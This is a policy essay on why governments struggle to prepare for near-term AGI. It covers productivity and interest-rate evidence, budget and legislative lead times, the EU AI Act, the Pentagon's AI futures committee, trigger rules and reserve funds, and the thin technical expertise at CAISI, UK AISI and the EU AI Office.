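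Officials at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, agree that AI will be transformative but are in "too early to tell" mode, according to Gulf Times' *The Fed is fixated on AI but not ready to make a Greenspan-size bet*. The title refers to Alan Greenspan, who ran the Fed in the 1990s and kept interest rates down because he believed the internet would let the economy grow faster without inflation. Productivity did boom from 1995 to 2004.

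Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chairman in 2026, has shown some of Greenspan's enthusiasm. In November he said AI could "supercharge idea generation" and keep growth well above its long-run average, AP reports. He also warned of widespread job losses and a fall in share prices, and said Fed staff had begun to evaluate scenarios. The Fed has therefore started to plan before AI's effects appear in the statistics, though its scenarios concern jobs, growth and markets rather than AGI.

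### What the 2026 data show

AI use is spreading quickly, but most of it is shallow. The share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, with no change in the question. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of executives conducted for the Federal Reserve banks of Atlanta and Richmond. The executives thought AI had made their firms more productive, but the measured gains lagged behind the gains they perceived.

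The St. Louis Fed asked workers instead. In three-quarters of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI, though mostly for a few tasks, according to The New Republic's *A New Study Suggests That Robots Aren’t Taking Your Job Anytime Soon*. The researchers asked users how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI and estimated a productivity gain of about 5%. People may be poor judges of such gains, as the executives in Baslandze and colleagues' study suggest.

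Companies have had trouble turning AI use into profit. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share reporting any effect on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37%. Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School said in the Harvard Gazette's *Why AI hasn’t triggered mass layoffs — yet* (2026) that only about a third of firms' AI experiments succeed. He said many employees have had no training and use AI "like glorified Google". He expects this to be temporary.

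AI is strongest in software, so software is a useful example of how a capability turns into economic effects. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI increased coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. Someone still has to decide what to build, check that it works and find people who want it. If writing code were a third of the work of making a product and AI did it instantly, the product would still take two-thirds as long.

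The clearest sign of AI in employment data is among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen use payroll records to compare workers in occupations more and less exposed to AI. Their August 2026 update found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers, but it found no widespread displacement. These workers are a small part of the labour force, so even a real and growing effect on them would barely change the national unemployment rate, which was about 4.1% in September.

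#### The dispute over productivity

There is more disagreement about whether AI has shown up in national productivity data than the second step of the argument implies. In *Understanding AI and Productivity*, Syverson (2026) reports that American output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022. He thinks AI may be contributing but doubts that it started the acceleration, because companies were investing very little in AI in mid-2022, before ChatGPT's release that November.

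*What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (Imas) reports that the economists Jason Furman and Erik Brynjolfsson both now see AI's effect in the aggregate figures. By contrast, *Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a Goldman Sachs analysis that found no such effect across the economy but did find gains of about 30% in two particular uses.

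CSIS offers three reasons to think that the acceleration was a delayed effect of the pandemic, when firms had kept more staff than they needed:

- The fall in the growth of labour input is enough to explain the whole acceleration.
- Total factor productivity, once the San Francisco Fed adjusts it for how intensively firms use their workers and machines, grew by only 0.07% in the year to early 2026. Output per hour grew by 2.5%.
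- Across industries, the hoarding of labour during the pandemic predicts which ones became more productive. Six measures of AI use do not.

The comparison across industries is the most persuasive of the three, because a general boom or slump could not produce that pattern. The total factor productivity figure is less conclusive. RAND explains that output per hour can rise because workers become more skilled, because they have more equipment, or because of total factor productivity, which is the growth left over after counting the first two. If AI helps mainly through new equipment, statisticians will attribute part of the gain to equipment. CSIS replies that growth in capital has slowed, which would be strange if AI equipment were causing the acceleration.

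Statisticians cannot look up AI's contribution in the American national accounts because the accounts have no line for it, as Highfill and Samuels (2026), who work at the agency that compiles them, note in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*. In their main model, they find that AI raises productivity, but the results are less robust under different assumptions about when AI became pervasive.

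GDP is an even worse place to look. Its growth is roughly the growth in output per hour plus the growth in hours worked, so a shrinking labour force, like America's in 2026, can offset productivity gains. Exame's *Crescimento artificial* (2026) reports that labour productivity rose in 13 of 14 quarters while GDP growth stayed near its two-decade average of 2.3%. An official who watched only GDP would have missed the productivity gains, whatever caused them.

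*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), by the Fed economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues, finds small and somewhat mixed effects on jobs and small effects on productivity. They think the recent productivity gains mostly began before generative AI spread, so the second step is roughly right. But they also write that most of the transition is probably still ahead, so they sensibly do not treat the small effects so far as a sign that large ones are far away.

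### How long a fast change can stay hidden

The first step of the argument assumes that economic statistics would change before transformative AI arrived. An example with invented numbers illustrates how late that change could come. If AI adds 0.05 percentage points to growth this year and its contribution doubles every year, it will add 0.1 points next year, 0.2 the year after, and 0.8 four years from now.

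A 0.8-point rise in productivity growth from AI would be eight times what CBO assumes, but it would still be hard to identify. Productivity growth has already risen by about 0.7 points since the 2010s, and economists disagree about why, so a further 0.8 points could be mistaken for another unexplained swing.

If the contribution doubled every four months, which is Anthropic's estimate for the growth of the tasks its models can complete, it would reach 0.8 points after 16 months. Starting in January 2027, AI would add only about 0.1 points to growth over all of 2027 and about 0.9 in 2028. The full-year figure for 2028 would come out in early 2029, when AI would already be adding 3.2 points at an annual rate. Officials who waited for that figure would have two years less to prepare than those who acted at the start.

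The four-month case assumes that output keeps pace with capability. The software results make this doubtful, since programmers who produced far more code released only somewhat more software. But if diffusion is slower, the statistics would be even less useful as a warning, because AI's effects would take longer to appear in them after the laboratories had succeeded.

Economic data that shows little effect from AI is still some evidence against short timelines. Take the official who put the chance of AGI within five years at 14% after hearing a laboratory's announcement. Suppose this official would have given the weak data of 2026 a 70% chance if AGI were that close, and a 90% chance if it were not. Bayes' rule then lowers the estimate to about 11%. Equally weak data in 2030 would be much stronger evidence against AGI in 2031, because the early effects should be harder to miss by then.

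Elmendorf told the Harvard Gazette that what has happened in the labour market so far has "very little predictive power" for the next five, ten or fifteen years. He thinks significant job losses are very likely, but over the coming couple of decades, so he is not defending the laboratories' dates.

### *AI as Normal Technology*

The best defence of relying on economic evidence comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* separates the invention of AI methods from the development of useful products and from their adoption by people and organisations. They expect the speed of adoption to determine how quickly AI changes the economy. They consider AI "normal" in the same sense as electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades while people remain in control of it.

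They give specific reasons to expect delay. Organisations have to rearrange work around a new technology before they benefit from it. Where mistakes can kill or ruin people, as in medicine, users and regulators want evidence of safety that takes years to collect. A high score on a law exam is weak evidence that a system can do a lawyer's job, because exams cover the parts of the job that are easiest to test.

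Electric power is the standard precedent. Rinehart (2026), testifying to the US Senate, quoted the economic historian Paul David, who called the electrification of factories "a long-delayed and far from automatic business". Early factories ran every machine from a single steam engine through shafts and belts. Replacing the steam engine with a large electric motor brought little benefit. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and laid out the building to suit the work. Many owners put this off until they needed a new factory.

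Narayanan and Kapoor's account of diffusion is a strong argument against expecting AGI to transform the economy within a year or two of its invention, but it gives little reason to infer that AGI is far off because economic statistics show little change. If adoption takes decades, offices and factories would look much the same in 2028 whether or not a laboratory had built an AGI by then. The account therefore supports officials who accept the laboratories' dates but doubt the consequences, and it counts against the claim that a nearby AGI would already be visible in the data.

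They argue separately that slow adoption holds back capability, because AI systems often need experience of real use to improve, as self-driving cars did. They also doubt that there will be a single moment when AGI arrives and everything changes. If they are right, the laboratories cannot get very far ahead of the economy. This argument has to be tested on what the systems can do, though, and productivity figures measure that only indirectly.

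#### Research automated inside a few companies

AI research may be an exception to slow diffusion. It happens mostly on computers, inside companies whose managers want to automate it, and a laboratory can use a new model before selling it. Adopting the model requires no new factory and involves far fewer regulators than it would in a hospital. METR estimated that progress inside Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed, and a speedup of this kind would not have appeared in any national productivity series.

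Such a change is hard to see in the national accounts, partly because statisticians usually value a company's in-house research at its cost. If the same budget produces twice as much progress, measured output need not rise. The AI companies are also small relative to the American economy. Anthropic's annualised revenue of $81 billion in October 2026 equals about 0.25% of American GDP. Even if all of it counted as American output, doubling it in a year would add only about 0.25 percentage points to national growth.

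The lag before AI appears in economic data matters more to a security agency than to a treasury. A model that can find and exploit software flaws becomes dangerous when one hostile group uses it, long before most firms have decided how to use it. For a treasury, the adoption delays Narayanan and Kapoor describe still apply after AI research is automated, because a laboratory cannot speed up its customers' reorganisation as much as it speeds up its own research.

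### Interest rates as a forward-looking test

Interest rates avoid part of this problem because they reflect what investors expect. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that a widespread belief in short timelines would raise real interest rates (rates after inflation). People who expect AI to make them much richer, or to kill them, have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer higher rates to persuade them to lend.

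A simple textbook version of the relationship is

r = ρ + γg + δ.

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and δ is the yearly chance of human extinction. With impatience of 1%, expected growth of 1.5%, γ equal to 1 and no extinction risk, the rate is 2.5%. If everyone expected 10% growth, it would be 11%. If expected growth stayed at 1.5% but everyone believed there was a 3% yearly risk of extinction, it would be 5.5%.

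In the forum post that preceded their paper, Chow and colleagues observed that real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly underestimating it. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) similarly cited interest rates as evidence that investors did not expect AGI soon. It listed high valuations for the owners of AGI among the signs to look for. Anthropic's share price arguably meets that condition, though ordinary profits could also justify it.

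#### What a long bond can miss

Low rates are good evidence that investors are not confident of AGI, but much weaker evidence that they think it very unlikely. If investors give a 20% chance to 30 years of 10% growth and an 80% chance to ordinary growth of 1.5%, the 30-year rate is only about 3.2% under the same assumptions as before. That is lower than 4.2%, the probability-weighted average of the rates for fast growth (11%) and ordinary growth (2.5%).

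This happens because a bond's price depends on how much investors will value the repayment. If the boom happens, everyone will be so rich after 30 years that the repayment will be worth almost nothing to them. The possibility of a boom therefore makes the bond worth about a fifth less than it would be if ordinary growth were certain. Spread over 30 years, that loss adds only about 0.7 percentage points to the yearly rate, and tariffs, deficits or a shift in inflation could easily hide a change that small.

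The direction of the effect is also disputed. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". More of the same goods would make future money less valuable, but new goods could make it more valuable, for example if money could buy an extra decade of healthy life in 2045 but not today. People would then have a reason to save more, and interest rates could fall.

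Central bankers also disagree about how AI would affect interest rates. Warsh has argued that AI could let the economy grow without inflation, allowing the Fed to cut rates. Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, said in November 2026 that a lasting increase in productivity growth could raise rates, because firms would want to borrow more to invest. Both could be right over different periods, so it is hard to infer beliefs about AGI from current interest rates.

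#### Bond yields around model releases

*Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines the days around new model releases to separate AI's effect on asset prices from other influences. It uses assets with no direct connection to AI, such as US Treasury bonds. If a release makes investors expect transformative AI sooner, the basic theory predicts that long-term yields will rise.

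The yields fell. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), which retests the result, estimates that the model releases of 2023 and 2024 together lowered yields by 1.5 percentage points, compared with an average yield of about 4.25%. According to the standard theory, investors either lowered their expectations of growth or came to think both catastrophe and extreme abundance less likely. This is an odd effect for better AI to have, but perhaps investors had expected even more from each model.

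The retest adds open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Yields rose by roughly 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points) around the typical open release, and with these releases included, the total effect was hard to distinguish from zero. A result that shrinks from 1.5 percentage points to almost nothing when the list of releases changes is too fragile for a finance ministry to use, although investors may think that open and closed models have different consequences.

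Interest rates could give earlier warning of AGI than productivity data, because they could rise before AGI arrived if enough investors came to expect it. However, investors are not an independent check on the laboratories, because they read the same benchmarks and listen to the same executives as governments do, and most of them have never seen an unreleased model.

### Indicators that move earlier

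A treasury can use economic data to see whether AI has begun to change jobs, prices and tax receipts, but not to judge how close a laboratory is to automating its own research. Officials who want earlier notice can watch several indicators that change before national output does, though each has a weakness.

- **Spending on computing.** Bloomberg's analysts expect AI-related capital spending to exceed $1 trillion in 2026 and $1.5 trillion in 2027. Data centres take time to build, so this spending comes well before any gain in output. It mostly reflects how much AI companies expect to sell.
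- **Prices of scarce inputs.** Carollo and colleagues find that memory chips and other inputs to data centres have become more expensive. A laboratory that sped up its research with AI would want more of them, but so would one that had simply gained customers.
- **Hiring of young workers in exposed jobs.** Payroll records arrive faster than productivity figures and can reveal a change in one occupation. A general fall in hiring would also hit newcomers hardest, so they need a comparison group.
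- **Finished work.** Software releases and downloads say more about economic effects than the amount of code does. They remain a poor guide to research that a laboratory keeps to itself.
- **Tests of models and measurements inside laboratories.** These can detect automated research directly. They depend on access that the companies control.

Governments could also improve the statistics they already collect. Huxiu reports that Republicans and Democrats have proposed an AI data bill, and Highfill and Samuels recommend further work on measuring AI in the national accounts. A separate line for AI would help CBO decide whether its assumption of 0.1 points is still right.

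## Budgets and laws that take years to change

Better indicators help only if somebody in government has the money and authority to act on them. Governments divide their work into departments, programmes and budget lines, and an official is responsible for each. Nobody is responsible for preparing for "AGI by 2028" unless a law or a budget has created that job. Officials can fully accept the laboratories' dates, discuss them as an interesting risk and then return to the decisions that are due that week. Their inaction has more to do with these deadlines than with disbelief, although it looks like disbelief from outside.

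### Budget calendars

US agencies start work on a budget about 18 months before the fiscal year it pays for. They receive guidance from the White House budget office in spring and send in their requests in the autumn. The president normally sends a combined request to Congress early the next year. When Anthropic made its submission in March 2025, the request for fiscal 2026 was well advanced. Even an American official who believed all of it could not have shaped a budget from the start before the one for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. The money would have arrived almost 19 months after the submission, just as the period in which Anthropic thought powerful AI could emerge was beginning.

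New programmes can wait even longer when Congress doesn't pass appropriations on time, because agencies then usually keep spending at the previous year's level and generally cannot start them.

The Pentagon plans further ahead, submitting a five-year programme with each annual request, so the one for fiscal 2027 runs to September 2031. Congress votes on the first year only, and the Pentagon revises the later years with each request. But a project already in the programme has an office, contractors and supporters in Congress, while a new one has to displace something else. The budget has little slack. The Senate Armed Services Committee authorised $1.14 trillion for fiscal 2027 against a request of $1.15 trillion, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). The committee did include a large new organisation, the drone command,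 but generals had already seen drones used in Ukraine.

| Plan | First guidance or proposal | Takes effect | Runs until |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal budget, fiscal 2027 | Spring 2025 | October 2026 | September 2027 |
| Pentagon five-year programme in the same request | Early 2025 | October 2026 | September 2031 |
| UK spending review of June 2025 | Late 2024 | April 2026 | March 2029 (March 2030 for investment) |
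| EU seven-year budget | July 2025 | January 2028 | December 2034 |
| China's 15th five-year plan | October 2025 | 2026 | 2030 |

The British Treasury planned to reopen departments' budgets in 2027. A minister who became convinced of short timelines in the autumn of 2025 could wait for that review, take money from an existing programme, or ask the Treasury for money from its reserve. The EU is even slower, because every member state has to agree to its seven-year budget. The officials who drafted the current proposal were allocating money more than nine years ahead. Von der Leyen's complaint about rigid budgets was fair, whether or not one accepts the AI forecast she attached to it.

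### The AI Act from proposal to delay

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Negotiators agreed on the text in December 2023, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. Its duties begin in stages, and some of the heaviest apply to "high-risk" systems. According to National Law Review, the high-risk systems that had to comply from 2 August 2026 included AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

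An amendment has since moved that date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. A company that sells software for screening job applicants will therefore have to meet these duties more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them.

The delay to the high-risk duties is weak evidence that European officials doubt the laboratories' timelines. Those duties cover particular uses of AI, many of them mundane, and the separate rules for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025. An official who expected AGI in 2027 might still have agreed that employers and banks needed technical standards before they could comply.

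The amendment also shows how quickly the EU can legislate. The Commission submitted it on 19 November 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that it entered into force on 27 July 2026, just over eight months later and only six days before the old deadline. Legislators hurried because existing law would otherwise have taken effect on a known date and businesses were complaining loudly, whereas a forecast of AGI sets no comparable deadline.

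### What can change in 24 months

If a quantity doubles every d months, then over a lead time of L months it grows by a factor of

2^(L / d).

For a programme that takes 24 months to go from decision to operation, a four-month doubling time means six doublings, or 64-fold growth, and a seven-month doubling time means about 11-fold growth.

| Lead time | Growth if doubling takes 4 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
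|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 8 months, as for the AI Act's amendment | 4-fold | 2.2-fold |
| 18 months, as for a US agency's budget | 23-fold | 6-fold |
| 24 months | 64-fold | 11-fold |

The best models of November 2026 could complete, at least half the time, tasks that take a person about a working week, mostly in software. By the end of a two-year government programme designed around such models, the slower trend would produce systems that can handle an 11-week project. The faster trend would multiply task length by 64, to more than a year of a person's work. With METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the multiple would be about 100, so a small error in the doubling time greatly changes a two-year forecast.

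These trends may not continue. Spending on computing cannot keep growing at its recent rate forever, and models still do badly at work that needs judgement. If task length doubled every four months for eight months and then stopped growing, the increase over two years would be fourfold. Even a 64-fold increase in task length would not make a model 64 times as useful. The calculation is still a good reason to distrust any two-year plan based on the unstated assumption that AI will stay as it is.

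For models' task lengths to grow no more than fourfold between decision and delivery, the cycle can last at most eight months on the faster trend or 14 months on the slower one. Every budget in the first table takes longer than 14 months.

### China's plans for adoption

Chinese planning documents show that a government can plan years ahead for AI without taking a position on when AGI will arrive. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its opinions on the "AI Plus" initiative. The initiative's targets are more than 70% adoption of new-generation smart devices and AI agents by 2027, more than 90% by 2030, and a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society" by 2035. The Communist Party's October recommendations for the 2026 to 2030 five-year plan adopted the initiative.

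These targets are for how widely AI is used. A Chinese laboratory could build an AGI in 2028 without changing the adoption rate much, and the country could reach 90% with only good chatbots and factory software. A provincial official whose superiors judge him by the adoption rate has much more reason to put AI into hospitals than to consider whether AI will soon automate AI research. The plan is therefore a poor guide to what China's leaders expect from AGI. They might doubt that it is near, or they might handle it through unpublished channels.

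China's government has acted quickly on AI despite its long-term plans. Its internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared, and final rules took effect that August. The regulator labelled them "interim", which made it easier to issue them before anyone knew how the technology would develop. The EU could not simply copy this method because it had more legislators and courts to satisfy.

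### Why governments are slow on purpose

Governments can save a lot of money by waiting. In 1982 Japan began a ten-year national project to build "fifth-generation" computers for AI, using special hardware designed for logical inference. Ordinary computers improved so fast that there was little demand for the special machines when the project ended. By then, Japan's plan had also helped prompt Britain to start its Alvey programme.

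Hurried buying can waste money even when the danger is real. In the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, Britain's health department spent £12 billion on protective equipment and lost about three-quarters of it to inflated prices and unusable stock, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee.

The AI Act is a good argument for legislating slowly. The Commission's 2021 text had no specific rules for general-purpose models. If the EU had passed it within a year, the new law would have contained nothing designed for ChatGPT. Because negotiations took longer, legislators could add a chapter on such models.

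Waiting also helps separate fashions from lasting needs, since many fashions fade within two years and most real needs do not. This works well when a true claim will still be useful after the wait. Someone who proposes a new railway, for example, can come back in the next spending review. But if a forecast that AGI will arrive in two years is correct, a government that waits two years to act on it will have no time left to prepare.

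### What governments do quickly

Governments can act faster than their usual budget and legislative schedules. The UK Treasury keeps a Contingencies Fund for urgent spending, normally limited to 2% of the previous year's authorised total. In March 2020, when hospitals were already filling up with Covid patients, Parliament raised the limit to 50% for one year. Governments usually get emergency powers after voters can see a danger, and people who fear an AI takeover doubt that voters would see it coming.

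Washington has also set short deadlines for AI. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so they could adopt the most advanced models quickly. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that the White House's superintelligence task force, which first met in October, also has a 120-day term. At a four-month doubling time, the length of tasks that models can complete would only about double in 120 days.

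Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA*, a commentary on the annual defence authorisation act, that the act for fiscal 2026 gives the Pentagon until June 2027 to set a standard way of assessing AI models. The Pentagon has until January 2028 to finish assessing its major AI systems. Basumallik and colleagues concede that Congress sometimes gives agencies unrealistically short deadlines, and a hasty test can be worse than none. They also quote the phrase "speed wins" from the AI strategy that Pete Hegseth issued in January 2026. The Pentagon has thus hurried to buy models but taken its time over how to assess them, and the budget cycle alone cannot explain that difference.

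### The Pentagon's committee on future AI

The same defence act created a body to look ahead. Senator Mike Rounds had proposed an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" on 31 July 2025, according to Congress.wiki's *Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee* (2025). Congress put a version of it into the defence act, which became law on 18 December. The proposal had no budget line of its own, but it became law in under five months because it was part of a bill that Congress passes every year.

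The final version has a blander name, the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, but kept the subject. The U.S. Congress, in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), gave it several tasks:

- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing systems more advanced than any that exist, including those that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence";
- analyse where AI models and the technologies behind them are heading, over several time horizons;
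- assess whether adversaries are pursuing AGI, and develop options for defence;
- work out what advanced AI would mean for commanders, including people's ability to override it.

The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, whose other members include the second-ranking officers of the military services. The law therefore addresses the complaint that nobody is responsible for the forecast. It required the Pentagon to set up the committee by 1 April 2026, have it meet at least every three months, and send Congress a report by 31 January 2027 that includes an unclassified part for the public.

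As of 30 June 2026, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public material indicating whether the Pentagon had set up the committee on time or whether the committee had met. The Pentagon has no duty to announce either, so its silence is weak evidence of neglect. The committee has no staff or budget of its own, and it may meet only three or four times before its report is due. Its members are busy and could easily hand the work to subordinates with less authority. Basumallik and colleagues note that the Pentagon has used similar committees to spur action on software modernisation and autonomous systems, but that others have served mainly as a signal from Congress.

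The record of an older Pentagon body, the Responsible AI Working Council, gives some reason for pessimism. The council, which coordinates the safe and lawful use of AI across the department, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Officials told the government's auditors that other priorities had prevented it from meeting. The council had no charter setting how often it should meet, whereas the law sets a minimum for the futures committee.

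Senator Jim Banks of Indiana is also watching the committee. On 3 March 2026 he wrote to Hegseth asking for a staff briefing within 60 days (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). Banks wanted the committee to examine whether AI could speed up its own development, whether that could give one country a lasting lead, and how the United States would detect China getting close. He wrote that nobody knew whether progress would be rapid or slow and that the Pentagon should prepare for both. Preparing for both is a sensible way to handle a disputed forecast, and it did not require agreeing with Anthropic about 2027.

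The committee's dates are less sensible. Its report is due 18 months after Rounds introduced his bill, and on the faster trend task lengths would grow about 23-fold in that time. The committee expires on 31 December 2027, three months before OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher, so if the laboratories are roughly right, the Pentagon will lose its AGI group shortly before it most needs one.

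### When the calendar becomes an argument

Officials can defend a two-year budget process as a protection against waste, but they cannot infer from it that AI will change little in two years. AI research continues during a spending review, and the review would take just as long whether AGI were two years away or 30. The length of the process therefore should not change anyone's estimate of when AGI will arrive.

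Officials are more likely to slip into treating a plan's assumptions as evidence against short timelines than to argue this openly. A department might write a plan to 2029 that assumes steady progress, because every plan has to assume something. A year later, somebody asks about AGI, and an official replies that it is not in the plan. The official is now using the assumption as a reason to discount short timelines, although nobody ever weighed the evidence for it.

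A department can fix this by adding a sentence to its plan saying that it assumed no AGI before 2029 for convenience, that it did not assess how likely this was, and that a named official will reconsider the assumption every six months. The department can then keep its slow procedure and still know which parts of the plan depend on a guess.

### Triggers and reserve funds

A trigger is a rule, written in advance, that starts an action when a measurable condition occurs. American unemployment insurance has used triggers for decades. When a state's unemployment passes a set level, extra weeks of benefits become available without a new vote. Congress only had to agree on how to recognize a recession, without predicting when the next one would come.

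The AI Act also contains a trigger, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its developer has used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. The developer then has to notify the Commission within two weeks. The rule applies whenever a model crosses that threshold. Its weakness is that it measures computing power rather than capability, and developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing power. The Commission can partly make up for this by changing the threshold, which doesn't require new legislation.

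In its 2025 amendment, the Commission proposed that the high-risk duties begin six or 12 months after it confirmed that standards and compliance tools were available, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. The Council and Parliament rejected this and chose fixed dates. Businesses could reasonably prefer a date they could plan for, since the timing of the Commission's decision would have been hard to predict. The proposed trigger would also have followed the progress of European standards bodies rather than the progress of AI.

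A trigger for AGI preparations would need a condition that outsiders can check, which is difficult with current measurements. GPT-5.6 Sol would have met a trigger set at 100 hours under one of METR's ways of counting cheating but not under another. Officials can reduce the problem by using several indicators and by having the trigger start a 30-day review with a named decision-maker instead of an automatic restriction. RAND's review similarly warned against automatic thresholds.

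Once a trigger goes off, the government needs money to act. A reserve fund is money that a legislature approves for a broad purpose before anyone knows exactly how much the government will need. If officials have also drafted contracts and legal powers beforehand, the fund could help cut a 24-month lead time to a few months.

Whether this beats acting at once depends on how good the trigger is. Return to the £1 billion programme that would avert a £20 billion loss, and to the official who puts the chance of AGI within five years at 14%. Doing nothing has an expected cost of £2.8 billion, and starting the programme now costs £1 billion. Now suppose that £20 million pays for a reserve and a trigger. The trigger goes off in time in 80% of the cases where AGI is coming, and gives a false alarm in 10% of the cases where it is not:

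- preparing the reserve and trigger costs £20 million;
- the programme goes ahead in about 20% of all cases, at an expected cost of £198 million;
- the missed cases add an expected loss of £560 million.

The total is about £780 million, which is less than the cost of starting now. But if the trigger caught only 70% of true cases, the total would rise to about £1.04 billion, and the official should start at once. The figures are invented, but they show why a government that plans to wait for a signal should spend money on making the signal reliable.

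Legislatures have good reasons to dislike reserves. Money without a named purpose is harder to scrutinise, and ministers are tempted to use it for whatever is urgent or popular. Setting clear conditions for release and requiring unspent money to be returned both reduce these risks. The Pentagon's futures committee could propose such conditions in January, since Congress has already told it to supply "measurable goals" for decisions about resources and budgets.

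## Thin technical expertise inside government

A trigger works only if somebody can measure its condition. AI companies hold most of the evidence on automated AI research: models that nobody outside has used, records of how much work those models do, and experiments on how much the models speed up researchers. METR needed eleven weeks with Anthropic's data and staff to estimate how fast the company's models were improving. An official without such access must either accept a company's claims or discount them.

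Officials who cannot look inside the laboratories face what economists call a problem of private information. George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars is the classic account. Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one will pay only an average price, so the owner of a good car cannot get what it is worth. Similarly, officials will discount a laboratory's claims by the same amount whether its research has doubled in speed or it is bluffing.

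Take the official who put the chance of AGI within five years at 14%. Suppose a government team could examine a laboratory's unreleased models and research records. It would find clear signs of acceleration with probability 0.8 if AGI were that close and 0.3 if it were not (invented figures again). Finding them would raise the official's estimate to about 30%:

(0.14 × 0.8) / (0.14 × 0.8 + 0.86 × 0.3) = 0.112 / 0.37 ≈ 30%

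If an inspection found signs of acceleration, they would justify the £5 billion programme, which needed a probability of 25%. If it found nothing, the official's probability would fall to between 4% and 5%, too low even for the £1 billion programme, which needed 5%. Without an inspection, the official stays at 14% and funds the £1 billion programme whether or not there are signs to find.

Most American officials have had little chance to inspect the laboratories' work. IFP, an American think tank, reports that companies keep much of their knowledge secret for competitive reasons, and that briefings to policymakers are infrequent and usually "high-level and sanitized". Weeks after Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, the agency that defends America's critical infrastructure still had no access to it.

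### CAISI, UK AISI and the EU AI Office

| | CAISI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Less than a third of UK AISI's | More than three times CAISI's | About 145, some 35 of them on the most capable models |
| Budget | $10 million a year, or about $15 million in fiscal 2026 with a loan | About £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | Part of the European Commission's budget |
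| Legal powers over companies | None | None | Demands for information and model access, and fines, since August 2026 |
| Access to unreleased models | Yes, by voluntary agreement | Yes, by voluntary agreement | No clear right before release |
| Published output | Assessments of Chinese models and research notes, largely halted since June 2026 | Test results and trend reports, drawing on work with more than 30 systems | Guidance and a code of practice |

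The staffing ratio comes from Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which also puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's. AP's eightfold funding ratio is higher because AP counts only CAISI's annual appropriation, while Transformer adds half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Mint's *AI oversight* gives the British budget, and AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports the extra £120 million.

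IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's effort as a share of government spending. It thinks CAISI could do all the work assigned to it in the AI Action Plan for $84 million.

The EU AI Office has much stronger powers. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) lists among them interviews with company staff, fines and exclusion from the EU market. In late August the Office sent its first formal requests for information, some about model safety and independent testing. If the answers are inadequate, it can evaluate a model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

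These powers may not cover the most important evidence. The AI Act generally exempts research and development on a model before it goes on the market. An official worried about 2028 would most want to inspect a powerful model that a laboratory used only to speed up its own research, but the laboratory could argue that the Office had no right to see it.

The Office is also understaffed. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* quotes a researcher's estimate that about 35 staff supervise the most capable models and that the job probably needs more than 150. Recruitment is slow, largely because the EU's rigid pay scales cannot match what AI companies offer. AP's story mentions 38 additional staff who will monitor companies, but this may be the same team, since the two figures are so close.

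### American expertise since 2025

Congress once had its own technical advisers. From the early 1970s the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) studied new technologies for both parties, on a budget that reached about $20 million a year. In 1988 it examined the Reagan administration's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles and warned that the software might fail catastrophically the first time the shield was used in war. Few members of Congress could have reached that judgement themselves, and the officials running the programme had strong reasons to avoid it.

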